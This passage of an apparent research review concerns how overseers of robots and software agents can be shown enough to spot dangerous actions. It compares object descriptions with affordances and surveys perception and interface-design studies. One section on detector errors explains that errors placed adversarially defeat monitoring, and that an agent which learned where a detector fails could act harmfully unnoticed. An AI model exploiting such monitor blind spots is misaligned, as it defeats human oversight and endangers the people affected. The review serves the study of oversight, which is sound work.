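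The other change would be to add situations from agents that behave badly to the sample that the algorithm learns from. The sample now comes from situations that a well-trained agent visits. In Pong, 228 candidate terms could in principle form 2²²⁸ descriptions, but only 1,951 turned up in 200,000 steps, which makes the calculation feasible. However, a competent agent seldom gets into serious trouble, so the sample may contain few of the situations that an overseer most needs to tell apart.

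### When the detectors make mistakes

The results so far assume that the terms are correct. Raman and colleagues also prove that if an adversary can choose where the errors fall, even tiny error rates remove all protection. In the proof, the adversary takes the two states with the largest Q-distance and finds every term that tells them apart. For each of those terms, the adversary makes the detector wrong in one of the two states and leaves it correct everywhere else. The two states then have the same description, so the abstraction error is as large as it can be. For example, a detector for "metal" could be right in 999,999 of a million kitchens and miss the spoon that starts a fire in the remaining one.

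The result applies equally to a detector for "can cause sparks", and it holds even if nobody tampers with the equipment. An agent that had learned where a detector fails could act harmfully there, while the detector's high average accuracy would falsely reassure the overseer.

Random errors are much less damaging. If a term's detector is right with probability p, independently in each state, two states that differ on that term still look different with probability p² + (1 − p)². For a detector that is 95% accurate, this is 90.5%. If the states differ on two such terms, at least one term still separates them 99.1% of the time. This favors recording both the property and the affordance, but only if the two detectors err independently. If the software infers "can cause sparks" from "metal", a mistake about the metal makes both terms wrong.

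### Replacing reward with harm

Abstraction error reflects danger only if the action values account for harm, which they don't for the robot rewarded only for hot potatoes. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports a simple navigation experiment in which an agent with no separate information about safety ended up giving uniformly low values to all states, risky or not. An abstraction error computed from those values would be small even for a vocabulary that ignored risk.

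We can avoid this by using expected harm in place of reward. This extends the published theory to compare oversight vocabularies, and the bound on lost reward doesn't automatically carry over. Let H(s, a) be the harm that action a would directly cause in state s, averaged over possible outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1. A vocabulary's harm error is the largest difference in H, for the same action, between two states with the same description.

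Suppose a microwave contains a plate, and switching the microwave on causes harm of 1 if the plate is metal and 0 if it is ceramic. The description "plate, microwave" fits both cases, so its harm error is 1. Any harm prediction based on that description will be off by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. Adding either the property "metal" or the affordance "can cause sparks by switching on" reduces the error to 0. The property and the affordance score the same here because harm error depends only on how a vocabulary groups states, not on what its terms mean.

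The two vocabularies begin to differ when someone thinks of a new danger. Suppose the robot can also hand the plate to its owner, who will burn her fingers if the plate has just been in an oven. There are now four kinds of plate to distinguish, because a plate can be metal or ceramic and either hot or cold.

| Terms added to "plate, microwave" | Harm error for sparks | Harm error for sparks and burns |
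|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| "metal" | 0 | 1 |
| "can cause sparks" | 0 | 1 |
| "metal" and "hot" | 0 | 0 |
| "can cause sparks" and "can burn someone" | 0 | 0 |

Neither the old affordance nor "metal" indicates that a ceramic plate is hot. But a vocabulary of properties may already include "hot" for some other reason. Farag and colleagues' benchmark, for example, includes temperature because of hazards such as cloth on a hot stove. Its 41 causes of harm don't include giving someone a hot plate, so an overseer whose affordances came from that list could not recognize the danger. An overseer with the benchmark's properties could, provided the system records temperature for plates.

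Gaps like this are hard to avoid. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), another benchmark of household hazards, takes its categories from safety standards and has one for thermal hazards. The two documents it started from listed only causes of injury to people, so its designers had to add property damage using a third standard and surveys about home insurance.

If nobody has recorded temperature, the overseer may still be able to infer it from past events. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which two states share a description but lead to different places. Once those states are merged, what happens next depends on how the agent got there. Similarly, an overseer who remembers that the plate came out of the oven two minutes ago knows something that the current description leaves out. Reading a log of past actions can partly make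 up for missing properties.

Affordance terms have the opposite strength. Like the rule against starting fires, they cope better with a new cause of a familiar harm.

### Affordances defined by intentions

Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, gave affordances a formal definition in reinforcement learning. They begin with an intent, which is the result that an action is supposed to have. Formally, an intent I_a gives, for each state s, the desired probabilities of the next states after action a. The agent can achieve the intent in s if

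d(I_a(s), P(· | s, a)) ≤ ζ

where P gives the actual probabilities of the next states, d measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1, and ζ (zeta) is a tolerance. An affordance is then a set of pairs of states and actions for which this holds. In a maze, for example, "move left" belongs to the set everywhere except next to a wall on the left.

As with Gibson's postbox, an object can afford an action whether or not the action is desirable. In Khetarpal and colleagues' example, a coffee machine affords making coffee even to someone about to go to bed.

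The definition can miss dangers. Suppose the intent of pressing start is a hot potato and no fire, but a spoon in the microwave creates a 30% chance of fire. The distance between the intended and actual results is then 0.3. A tolerance of 0.1 drops the action from the list, and a tolerance of 0.4 keeps it as a way to heat the potato, so the list doesn't mention fire in either case. We could add "start a fire" as an intent, but a 30% chance of fire is at a distance of 0.7 from certain fire, so only a very loose tolerance would include it. An overseer would do better to list every action whose chance of harm exceeds some small threshold. As future work, Khetarpal and colleagues suggest modelling side effects that match none of the intents.

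What they prove concerns planning. If an agent plans as though its intents always came true, it loses at most

2ζγR / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest possible reward. With ζ = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this is 18, again more than any agent can earn. A second theorem covers agents that learn from limited data what their actions do. A short list of affordances leaves less to learn but may omit good actions, so with little data a list of medium length can work best. Their experiments in a 19-by-19 maze agreed with this, and longer lists became better as the data grew. Affordances also made planning much faster in large mazes.

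The saving comes from treating every action outside the list as impossible. This is reasonable for an agent trying to plan quickly, but it would be a serious mistake for an overseer, because the missing actions might be the dangerous ones.

### Affordances for language models

Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, extended the theory to agents that follow verbal instructions, such as "pick up the orange block". They argue that it can be enough for a language model to have a partial world model, which predicts the effects of only the actions that an affordance list allows.

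They prove that an agent which reliably completes long tasks must have such a partial model implicit in its choices. The proof shows how to extract the model by offering the agent a choice between two tasks, each of which involves taking the same action n times. One task requires a certain outcome to occur at most k times, and the other requires it to occur more than k times. A competent agent picks the task that is more likely to succeed, so the value of k at which it switches reveals its estimate of the outcome's probability. With n = 100 and an agent whose chance of success is within 0.1 of the best possible, the typical error in this estimate is about 0.055.

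In principle, an overseer could use this to find out whether a robot expects sparks when it presses start, without looking inside its network. But the theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover irreversible harm, such as a kitchen burning down. It also applies only to actions on the affordance list.

Another theorem concerns search. If a task takes L steps and the agent considers n actions at each, it may have to try about n^L sequences. For a three-step task, using a list of affordances to reduce 40 actions to 5 cuts the number of sequences from 64,000 to 125. But if the list omits an action that the task needs, the agent will never succeed. The agent can avoid this by occasionally trying actions outside the list, which provably lengthens the search by only a modest factor that grows with L. The same precaution would suit a monitoring system that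 normally checks only listed affordances.

The experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together. With three blocks, a language model that considered every action found no rewarding state within its budget of four simulations. When a language model first listed the available actions, the search took 2.75 simulations on average, and the robot finished in five steps, compared with two when the list was perfect. The advantage persisted with five and seven blocks, though there were only four runs of each.

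Khetarpal and colleagues also tested what happens when the affordances are wrong. In a task of stacking three blocks, they gave the planner a perfect model of the world (the simulator itself) and varied only the accuracy of its affordances. Performance fell as accuracy fell, and badly wrong affordances led to what they call catastrophic failures, especially when the planner had little time to search. Here "catastrophic" means that the planner failed at its task, not that anyone came to harm. Similarly, if a wrong list of affordances determines what an overseer looks at, accurate information about everything else may not help.

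### Who does the computing

The robot's language model derived its affordances from statements about objects. One rule in its instructions was that a block is movable only if its colour is present in the scene and nothing is on top of it. This approach resembles STRIPS, a planning program from 1971 that gave each action a set of preconditions. Khetarpal and colleagues acknowledge the similarity in their 2020 paper.

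We can write the general case as

A = F(o, e)

where o is a description of the objects, e describes the agent's embodiment, and F works out the affordances A. If two states have the same object description, then F gives the same affordances for both. So affordances computed in this way can never separate states that the object description merges, and they may merge some that it separates. Their harm error is at least as large as that of the description they came from. This doesn't apply to affordances that a system detects directly from a camera image, which might pick up something that the object description left out.

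The computation can be large. For an action that involves two objects, the order matters, since putting a cup on a laptop is different from putting a laptop on a cup. An average scene in Farag and colleagues' benchmark has 96 objects, so each such action has 96 × 95 = 9,120 ordered pairs, twice the 4,560 unordered pairs. The benchmark has three of these actions (place, pour and wipe) and ten that involve a single object, which makes 28,320 possible entries. Most make no sense, such as pouring a chair onto a lamp, but they still have to be ruled out. The number of entries grows roughly with the square of the number of objects, so a scene with 124 objects has 15,252 ordered pairs per two-object action. A hazard that depends on three objects, such as a spoon on a plate in a microwave, needs a further search.

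By comparison, listing 18 properties for each of 96 objects takes only 1,728 entries. A list of only the harmful affordances would be even shorter, because these scenes contain about 12 potential hazards on average.

The choice of vocabulary is therefore partly a choice of who applies F. With object descriptions, the overseer applies it, perhaps under time pressure and for a body unlike a human one. With affordances, software applies it in advance, and the overseer depends on the software's model of the agent and of what can go wrong. Letting the agent compute its own list would be convenient, because it already has to plan its actions, but risky, because an agent that has mistaken the metal spoon for plastic would leave sparks off the list just when it was about to cause them.

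## Experiments on how people sort and see scenes

Overseers who get only a list of objects have to work out what the agent could do. That may be easy if people already do this whenever they look at a scene. Psychologists have tested whether they do, mostly by checking if scenes people see as similar share objects or possible actions.

### Sorting scenes by what people do in them

Greene, Baldassano and colleagues argued in *Affordances Provide a Fundamental Categorization Principle for Visual Scenes* (2014) that people categorize scenes mainly by the actions possible in them (their affordances). Their example was a modern kitchen, which shares many objects with a shop that sells kitchen equipment and few with a medieval kitchen. Most people would still group the two kitchens together, presumably because both are for cooking. The published version, *Visual scenes are categorized by function*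 (2016), uses the term "functions" instead of "affordances".

Online participants saw two photographs side by side and judged whether both belonged in the same category. About 5 million trials gave a distance between each pair of 1,055 categories, with larger distances for pairs that people rarely put together. The analysis used the 311 categories whose members people agreed on most.

To describe the same scenes by function, the researchers took 227 activities from the American Time Use Survey, a US government record of how people spend their days. In another 1.4 million trials, participants ticked the activities that people would typically do in a scene. Each category then had a list of 227 numbers, such as the share of participants who ticked food preparation. The distance between two lists u and v is

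1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 0 if two categories have the same pattern of activities and 1 if they have none in common.

This distance correlated at .50 with the distances from people's judgements. The correlation was .39 for features from a neural network that recognizes objects, .33 for lists of the objects in each scene, and .27 for how close the category names are in meaning. Because participants disagreed with each other, even a perfect model could reach only about .76.

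The descriptions overlap, since places with similar activities tend to contain similar things. To separate them, Greene and colleagues predicted people's judgements from functions, network features and objects together, then checked how much worse the prediction became without each one. All three explained 29.1% of the variation in judgements. This fell to 15.9% without functions but only to 29.0% without objects, so object lists added almost nothing to the other two descriptions.

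People may still use objects to work out what a scene is for. Someone might recognize a stove, infer that the room is for cooking, and sort it with other rooms for cooking. The analysis would then give much the same result, because the objects would affect the sorting only through the function. The experiment is good evidence that people sort scenes by function, but it doesn't show whether they notice the function or the objects first.

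It also measured typical activities, which are closer to Henlein and colleagues' telic affordances than to everything a scene makes possible. The kitchen with the metal spoon and the one with the wooden spoon would both count as kitchens and have identical lists of activities. Greene and colleagues found that the lists differed mainly between sociable indoor places and solitary outdoor ones, between work and leisure, and between transport or industry and food or farming, and none of these differences would help an overseer notice a fire risk.

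### What brain scans add

Groen, Greene and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity*, tried to reduce the overlap between functions, objects and network features before collecting any data. They picked 30 scene categories for which the three gave very different distances between categories. Twenty people in a brain scanner saw photographs of these scenes for half a second each while doing an unrelated task with a small cross on the screen. On another day, they arranged the same photographs within a large circle by dragging them, with similar scenes close together.

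The table shows how much of the variation explained by all three descriptions together was unique to each one. The rest was shared by two or three descriptions. The last two columns are for brain areas that respond strongly to scenes.

| Description | Same-or-different judgements, 311 categories | Sorting in a circle, 30 categories | Parahippocampal place area | Occipital place area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
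| Functions | 45% | 38% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Network features | 7% | 29% | 71% | 69% |
| Objects | 0.4% | 1% | 5% | 2% |

Functions again contributed most to how people sorted the scenes, though their average correlation with the sorting (.29) was not reliably higher than that of network features (.26). The percentages also depend heavily on the choice of scenes. When Groen and colleagues reanalysed the earlier same-or-different judgements using only these 30 categories, the share for network features rose from 7% to 28%.

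The brain responses were very different. In both scene areas, network features explained most of what any of the descriptions could explain, and functions added almost nothing. Results from a third were too unstable to interpret.

One possible reason is that the brain represents functions elsewhere. A search of the whole brain did find activity that matched functions, near areas that respond to faces and bodies. But most of the scenes that stood out there showed people doing things, so the activity may have been a response to the people or their movement. The activity also didn't match how the participants had sorted the photographs.

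Groen and colleagues also suggest that functions matter mainly when people compare scenes, which they did while sorting but not in the scanner. When the researchers scanned eight people who silently named each scene, the contribution of functions did not clearly increase, but naming a scene isn't the same as comparing it with another. *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior* gives some support to the idea that the task matters. The brain regions whose activity predicted how fast people responded largely differed between judging whether a scene was natural or man-made and putting it in a more specific category. If comparison brings functions to mind, overseers might notice more about an agent's actions by viewing several episodes side by side than by watching one camera feed.

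Thornton and Tamir (2024), in *Neural representations of situations and mental states*, found a closer link between situations and actions. They could reconstruct people's brain pattern for a situation by adding up the patterns for different actions, weighting each action by how often it occurs in that situation. Because the weights are frequencies, the result reflects what people tend to do in a situation more than what they could do. This could mislead an overseer, who may expect a robot in a kitchen to do what people usually do there.

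### Walking, swimming and climbing

A later paper from Groen's group, *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior* (Bartnik and colleagues, 2025), used a much narrower set of actions: walking, cycling, driving, swimming, boating and climbing. The researchers compared people's judgements of which actions a scene allows with brain scans and with the features of neural networks.

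In *Humans and CNNs see differently*, an early report on the project, Bartnik and Groen (2023) collected 231 photographs of everyday places, and 152 people marked the possible actions, objects, materials, general layout and type of scene. About 22 people judged each property of each photograph. Similarity in possible actions correlated only .30 on average with similarity in the other properties, which correlated .61 on average with each other.

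Affordances therefore seem to carry information that is hard to infer from a list of objects. But even with a low correlation, affordances could still be computable from a good enough description. Whether someone can swim in a lake depends on a few facts, such as the water's depth, and two lakes can differ in depth while matching in nearly everything else. The researchers also avoided photographs with prominent objects, which probably made object labels less useful than they would be in a cluttered kitchen.

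Unlike the 2018 study, this one found that the brain's scene areas represent affordances separately from objects, materials and the type of scene. Bartnik and Groen suggest that the earlier result may have differed because that study covered a wider range of actions and environments, or because it measured affordances differently. Participants in the scanner judged possible actions, judged objects or did an unrelated task, and Bartnik and colleagues report that the affordance signal did not depend on the task. However, a conference abstract from the project, *Unveiling task-dependent action affordance representations* (2024), had described the signal as task-dependent, so the finding that the task made no difference is less secure.

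The group then measured timing with scalp electrodes. In *Temporal misalignment in scene perception* (2025), signals related to the ways of moving appeared within 200 milliseconds of seeing a scene. These signals made a separate contribution, at different times from signals related to objects and simple visual features. Another team's *Early spatiotemporal dynamics of navigational affordance coding in the dorsal visual cortex* also found that signals about routes through a scene emerge early.

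This is encouraging for people who design warnings, because it suggests that the brain can register that a path is walkable without slow reasoning. But a signal in the brain doesn't show that the person has noticed anything or could report it. Recognizing that a microwave will spark is also much harder, because it depends on facts about metal that people have to learn and may have to recall.

### Where neural networks differ from people

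Bartnik and colleagues also tested networks trained to classify objects or scenes, or to do other visual tasks. The networks' features matched people's affordance judgements less well than their object judgements. Training directly on affordance labels reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. In University of Amsterdam's *What the human brain can do that AI can't* (2025), Groen says that networks with this training could "somewhat approximate" human judgements, but that their internal calculations still did not match the brain patterns. An earlier version of the paper, *Distinct representation of navigational action affordances in human behavior*, reports that the match was best when the researchers paired visual features with a language model that handles both images and text.

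An experiment with drawn paths gave a similar result. In *Human and Deep Neural Network Alignment in Navigational Affordance Perception*, participants drew the path they would take through each scene, and they tended to choose similar paths. Deep neural network features correlated much less with these paths than with the objects in the scene.

All of these comparisons use human judgement as the standard, which would be wrong for many robots. Roboticists who train detectors on affordance labels need the detectors to identify correctly what the robot can do. If a network rates a staircase as impassable, its rating differs from people's but may be correct for a robot on wheels.

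*The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text* (Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models that process both images and text with 2,043 people. The researchers used 40 photographs they had never published, so the models could not have seen them in training. Each model described all 40, while most people wrote only a few descriptions. Three of the 15 tasks concerned affordances: listing possible actions, telling a blind person how to walk through the scene, and saying where to sit. The models came close to human answers on general knowledge, such as naming the objects or the type of scene, but not on affordances. Neither different prompts nor explicit spatial information removed this difference, and newer models did no better than older ones.

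The models tested include GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better. The score measured how closely a model's answers resembled the range of human answers. A model could therefore do badly by pointing out a sensible place to sit that no participant had mentioned.

To explain the gap, Rosenberg and colleagues examined collections of image captions and found few descriptions of what a person could do in the scene. People tend not to say what their listeners already know, and anyone looking at a picture of a chair knows that it is for sitting on. So although people sort scenes largely by function, they tend to write about other things. An overseer writing a report on a robot may likewise leave out what the robot could do, even though its abilities are far less obvious to the reader than a person's.

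### Judging what another body can do

Participants in these experiments looked at ordinary places and mostly thought about human activities. They weren't watching an agent or looking for a harmful action. Of Rosenberg and colleagues' tasks, the closest to that was judging how safe one would feel walking alone in the scene. That judgment concerns danger to the viewer, as most of Gibson's examples did. A kitchen where a robot is about to start a fire might feel safe to walk through.

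People can allow for a different body when judging possible actions, at least to some extent. In *Body size as a metric for the affordable world*, objects of similar size generally had similar affordances, but similarity dropped sharply around the size of the human body. When participants imagined having a body the size of a cat or an elephant, the drop shifted to match the imagined size. The journal eLife assessed the findings as valuable but the evidence as incomplete.

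So an overseer who thinks about the robot's size may be better at judging what it can reach. But the overseer may forget to do this, because people so quickly and easily see what they could do themselves. A parent might store drain cleaner on a high shelf, where no child can reach it, without considering that the household robot can. The parent might also make the opposite mistake and expect a robot on wheels to come upstairs and help in an emergency.

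It is even harder to picture what a software agent could do, because it has no body to imagine. Someone who sees a folder of customer files on a screen may think of opening one and reading it. An agent with the right permission could delete all of them in a second, and the folder's appearance doesn't show whether the agent has that permission. To save space, a display could leave out actions that any person would expect and show only where the agent's abilities differ from a person's.

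## Experiments with people who supervise machines

Power-plant operators cannot see the process they are responsible for, so they rely on instruments, and the control-room designer decides what those instruments show. In *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) proposed an approach to this decision called ecological interface design. One of its goals is to "reveal the affordances of the work domain" on the screen. "Affordances" is Gibson's word for what an environment offers an animal. Researchers have since compared such displays with ordinary ones, and others have tested ways of explaining learning agents to people. These experiments are the closest evidence on whether overseers do better with object labels or affordances, although none compares the two directly.

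Control rooms traditionally have one indicator for each sensor. To show the weakness of this design, Vicente and Rasmussen imagine tying a shoe by typing commands to two robot arms. You can't see the shoe, only 15 dials that give the coordinates of the shoe, each lace and each arm. Even if every dial were accurate, it would be hard to tell from them that a lace had snapped.

### The abstraction hierarchy

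Their alternative starts from Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, which describes a plant at five levels, from its purposes down to the appearance of its parts. For anything at one level, the level above gives the reason and the level below gives the means. A pump runs to supply water, for example, and the plant needs the water to meet demand. Vicente and Rasmussen sorted some of Gibson's affordances the same way. Swimming and walking are means of getting about, which may be a means of finding privacy.

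They applied the hierarchy to DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation), a simulated plant for research. Two supply lines, each with a pump and three valves, feed water to two reservoirs. Each reservoir has a heater, and heating an empty reservoir damages it. The operator must keep one reservoir at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C while meeting customers' demand for water. Either line can feed either reservoir, so a change meant for one can upset the other.

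| Level | In DURESS | On the ordinary display? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | target temperatures and demand for water | yes |
| Abstract function | balance of mass and energy in each reservoir | no |
| Generalized function | flows of water and heat | no |
| Physical function | settings of valves, pumps and heaters | yes |
| Physical form | layout of the parts | yes |

Experimenters call the ordinary display P, for "physical", and the new one P+F, for "physical and functional". P shows 16 values, such as the temperature of each reservoir and the setting of each valve. P+F shows those 16 and 18 more, including the flow through each valve and the energy entering and leaving each reservoir.

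Vicente and Rasmussen drew much of the added information as shapes. The volume of water V in a reservoir changes at the rate

dV/dt = (W_in − W_out) / ρ

where W_in and W_out are the masses of water flowing in and out each second, and ρ is the density of water. On the screen this becomes a funnel, with the inflow as its width at the top and the outflow as its width at the bottom. If the funnel is wider at the top, the water level should be rising, and if the level is falling instead, the reservoir is probably leaking. Another drawing represents the temperature,

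T = E / (Vρc)

where E is the energy stored in the water and c is its specific heat. It helps the operator see whether a change in temperature came from a change in energy or in the amount of water.

### Watching the plant

In his doctoral thesis, *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* (1991), Vicente reported that nobody had yet tested a display based on the full hierarchy against another kind. He therefore ran an experiment with 24 graduate students, which he also described in *Memory recall in a process control system* (1992). Half of the students were studying mechanical or nuclear engineering, and the other half had never majored in science or engineering.

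Each student used both displays, on different days. They watched the plant run for 25 to 30 seconds, then the screen went blank and they estimated all 34 values from memory. They also had to decide whether anything had gone wrong and, if so, what. Some runs were normal. Others had a leak, a blocked valve or a change in the temperature of the incoming water. A third kind mixed values from several runs, so the plant's behaviour was physically impossible.

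Participants were better at diagnosis with P+F, whether they were telling impossible runs from real ones, telling faults from normal running, or naming the exact type of event. Eleven of the 12 engineering students were better at naming the type of event with P+F, and the other did equally well. Among the 12 other students, seven did better with P+F and four did worse. The added information may therefore help mainly people who already understand the physics, though Vicente found no reliable difference between the groups in one of two statistical analyses. The owner of a household robot is probably more like the second group.

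Students remembered the functional values better with P+F, the larger display, but they remembered the physical values better with P, which Vicente attributes to P having fewer values to watch. People who made smaller errors in remembering functional values also tended to diagnose better (a correlation of about .4 in size). The link with physical values was weaker (about .2) and not statistically significant. With only 24 people, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

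With P, the values students recalled fitted the laws of physics about equally well whether the run had been possible or impossible. With P+F, the values they recalled from impossible runs fitted much less well, as accurate memories would. Students using P had to work out 18 of the 34 values themselves, and they may have done so by assuming the plant was working normally. An overseer who fills gaps in a robot's log in the same way could remember an odd episode as an ordinary one.

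### Running the plant

The students in that experiment only watched the plant. In *Designing for Adaptation to Novelty and Change*, Hajdukiewicz and Vicente had 16 engineering students run it themselves for about 25 hours each, with eight students using each display. In each of 80 trials, a student had to start up the plant and then hold both temperatures and both outflows on target for five minutes. During the last 20 trials, the researchers changed how quickly the plant responded to its controls, from ten times faster than usual to ten times slower.

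The students with P+F finished sooner both before and after the change. Their trials took 24% longer after it, compared with 43% longer for students with P. The time they spent drifting above and below the targets before settling rose by 58%, compared with 112% for students with P. These smaller increases are better evidence about unfamiliar conditions than a difference in speed alone, because they show that the change itself harmed performance less with P+F.

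But in the ordinary trials, students with P+F overshot their targets by more than students with P did. If a brief overshoot could burst a tank, overshooting less might matter more than finishing early.

Two of the eight students with P also coped well with the change. They had found simple rules, such as setting the first heater to the same number as the first reservoir's demand. People can sometimes work out functions from a description of parts, at least when the arithmetic is easy and they have many hours of practice.

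In a second experiment, 16 other students all used P+F. For the last 20 trials, the researchers kept changing the scales on either the functional drawings or the readings for individual components. Completion times rose by 33% when they disrupted the drawings and by 14% when they disrupted the readings. In the disrupted drawings, a vertical line no longer meant that inflow matched outflow, although the values were still on the screen. Part of P+F's advantage therefore comes from how it looks, and a written list of the same facts might help much less.

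### What the better display changed

P+F adds functions to a description of objects. Neither DURESS experiment included a display of functions alone, so the results don't show whether functions could replace the objects. They support showing both, which is also the safer choice when no one can list every use of an object.

P+F also contains facts that P lacks. When a valve is blocked, P+F shows that the valve is set to open but no water is flowing through it. P shows only the setting, so the operator has to infer the blockage from its effect on the reservoir. Vicente and Rasmussen themselves say that operators generally can't work out the higher-level variables from component readings during a fault. A similar kitchen experiment would compare "spoon, microwave" with "spoon, microwave, spoon is metal, can cause sparks". If overseers did better with the longer description, the improvement might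 come entirely from the word "metal".

Drawings can help people notice changes even when they add no information. In an experiment described in *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* (Andrade, Quinlan and colleagues, 2020), 13 trainee anaesthetists watched simulated vital signs. They noticed changes faster and more accurately when the screen showed sliding bars or a hexagon than when it showed only numbers. The bars represented the same measurements as the numbers, such as heart rate and blood pressure.

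The same review gives reasons for caution about new displays. Of its 16 studies, 12 found faster detection or responses and 10 found better accuracy or treatment, but Andrade and colleagues thought that flawed methods weakened some of these results. The hexagon's manufacturer left it out of the next model because very few customers used it. Clinicians may have been reluctant to give up a display they knew. The designers also had to give every vital sign an arm of equal length so that a healthy patient would produce a regular hexagon. As a result, a serious change in one sign could look smaller than a serious change in another. A single danger score for a robot could hide a serious problem in a similar way.

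The main difficulty in applying these displays to our question is that they describe a plant, and the faults in DURESS are breakdowns that nobody chose. Vicente and Rasmussen say that their hierarchy doesn't explicitly represent any controlling agent. The flow through a valve is the same whether a person or a program opened it, so most of the functional variables are not affordances in the strict sense. They are closer to properties and relations, calculated from other properties and arranged by purpose. An overseer could use them to see that a reservoir was about to overflow, but not which of several agents could cause the overflow or was inclined to.

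A display for DURESS can also be built around physical laws. Vicente and Rasmussen accept that a designer may leave out a property that later turns out to matter, such as the tension in a shoelace. But they argue that because mass and energy are always conserved, a display based on those laws gives operators something to rely on even in a fault that nobody foresaw. Most agents work in surroundings without a comparable law, so an agent can delete the wrong customer file without appearing to break one.

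### What a learning agent expects from its actions

Studies of learning agents deal with choices more directly, but they differ in what they measure. An overseer might understand in general how an agent decides, predict its next action, or catch an unsafe action in time to stop it. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. If an agent acts unsafely in one episode out of 100, someone who always predicts safe behaviour will be right 99% of the time without catching any unsafe actions.

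*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) measured understanding and prediction separately. The 124 participants, none of whom had ever taken a course in AI, watched an agent play a simple war game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack one of four areas of a map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damaging friends or taking damage.

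Some participants saw saliency maps, which highlight the objects that most affect an agent's estimates. To make them, the researchers altered one thing at a time, for example by turning a friendly fort into an enemy one, and measured how much the agent's estimates changed. Other participants saw reward bars, which show what the agent expects from each possible attack. There was a separate bar for each of six kinds of reward, such as damage to a friendly fort. The agent's total estimate for action a in situation s is

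Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

where each Q_c is the bar for one kind of reward c, and the agent picks the action with the highest total. A third group saw both kinds of explanation and a fourth saw neither.

At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. Those who had seen both reward bars and saliency maps gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither. People who had seen reward bars did better than people who hadn't (p = .012), while the advantage for saliency maps was less certain (p = .086).

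For an overseer, the most interesting result is that only eight participants noticed a flaw in the agent, and all eight had seen the reward bars. The agent had learned to expect penalties for hitting friends even when it was attacking enemies, because it had sometimes attacked at random during training. After training, it apparently never attacked a friend when it had an alternative, so the mistake was hard to see in its behaviour. One of the eight wrote that the agent seemed to be afraid of being given a map with nothing but friendly forts.

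This suggests that people can find a hidden problem in an agent's values when they see what it expects from each action. The evidence is fairly weak, because most people with reward bars missed the flaw, and the researchers picked this theme out of 18 because it differed between the groups. The flaw also made the agent too cautious, whereas overseers worry more about agents that aren't cautious enough. And the bars show the agent's preferences as well as its options, which is more than a list of affordances would show.

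Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death. Of the 15 people who noticed this, 10 had seen the maps.

Neither explanation was consistently better for prediction. People with both explanations described the agent best, but at three of the 14 decisions they predicted its choice least accurately, and people with neither predicted it most accurately. Those with both apparently had too much to consider, and they ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. At another decision, which depended on the agent's health, everyone who had seen only reward bars predicted wrongly.

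Other studies also cast doubt on whether saliency maps help people predict what agents will do. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted a Pac-Man agent's behaviour equally well from maps that highlighted objects and from plain screenshots. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) argue that the explanations people draw from such maps are often subjective and impossible to test. They recommend using the maps to explore what an agent might be doing, not to explain it.

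### What one action makes possible next

Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, first studied how people explain agents in their own words. Thirty people watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II and wrote 240 explanations. They often mentioned a later action that the current one made possible, such as training soldiers in order to attack. These explanations have the form "A enables B, and B causes C". The enabling step is close to an affordance, since it concerns what the agent will be able to do.

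The researchers then built a system that produces such explanations, which they call distal. One example might be that the agent is training a soldier to make an attack possible, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings. An ordinary causal explanation would include the larger army and the goal but not the attack.

Ninety people took part in the main experiment. Each saw three scenarios based on StarCraft II, one with no explanation, one with causal explanations and one with distal explanations. They then watched new clips. In the adversarial scenario (destroying an enemy base) and the rescue scenario, they had to predict the agent's next action. In the collaborative scenario, where their task was to help the agent, they had to say what they would do next themselves. The table shows the share of correct answers.

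| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Collaborative | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations, which tell people what an action makes possible, were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the collaborative one. Their clearest benefit was therefore in helping people decide how to cooperate with the agent. An overseer has more use for predictions of the agent's own behaviour. For those predictions, the gains over causal explanations were 7 and 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

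The two kinds of explanation also differed in where their reasons came from. The causal explanations came from a model of the game, so they gave reasons why an action would be good, whether or not those were the agent's reasons. For the distal explanations, the researchers trained a decision tree, a chain of simple tests on the situation, to imitate the agent's choices, and took the reasons from the tree. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the distal explanations describing the agent more accurately.

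This approach works only if the tree imitates the agent accurately. The tree predicted the agent's next action 97% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 68% of the time for a simulated walking robot. An overseer of the robot would often read reasons for an action that the robot wasn't going to take.

Explanations of this form could still be useful as warnings. "The robot is fetching matches so that it can light a candle" points out a danger before the candle is lit. But Madumal and colleagues measured people's predictions and their ratings of the explanations, and didn't ask anyone to stop a harmful act.

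### Showing people what a robot can and can't do

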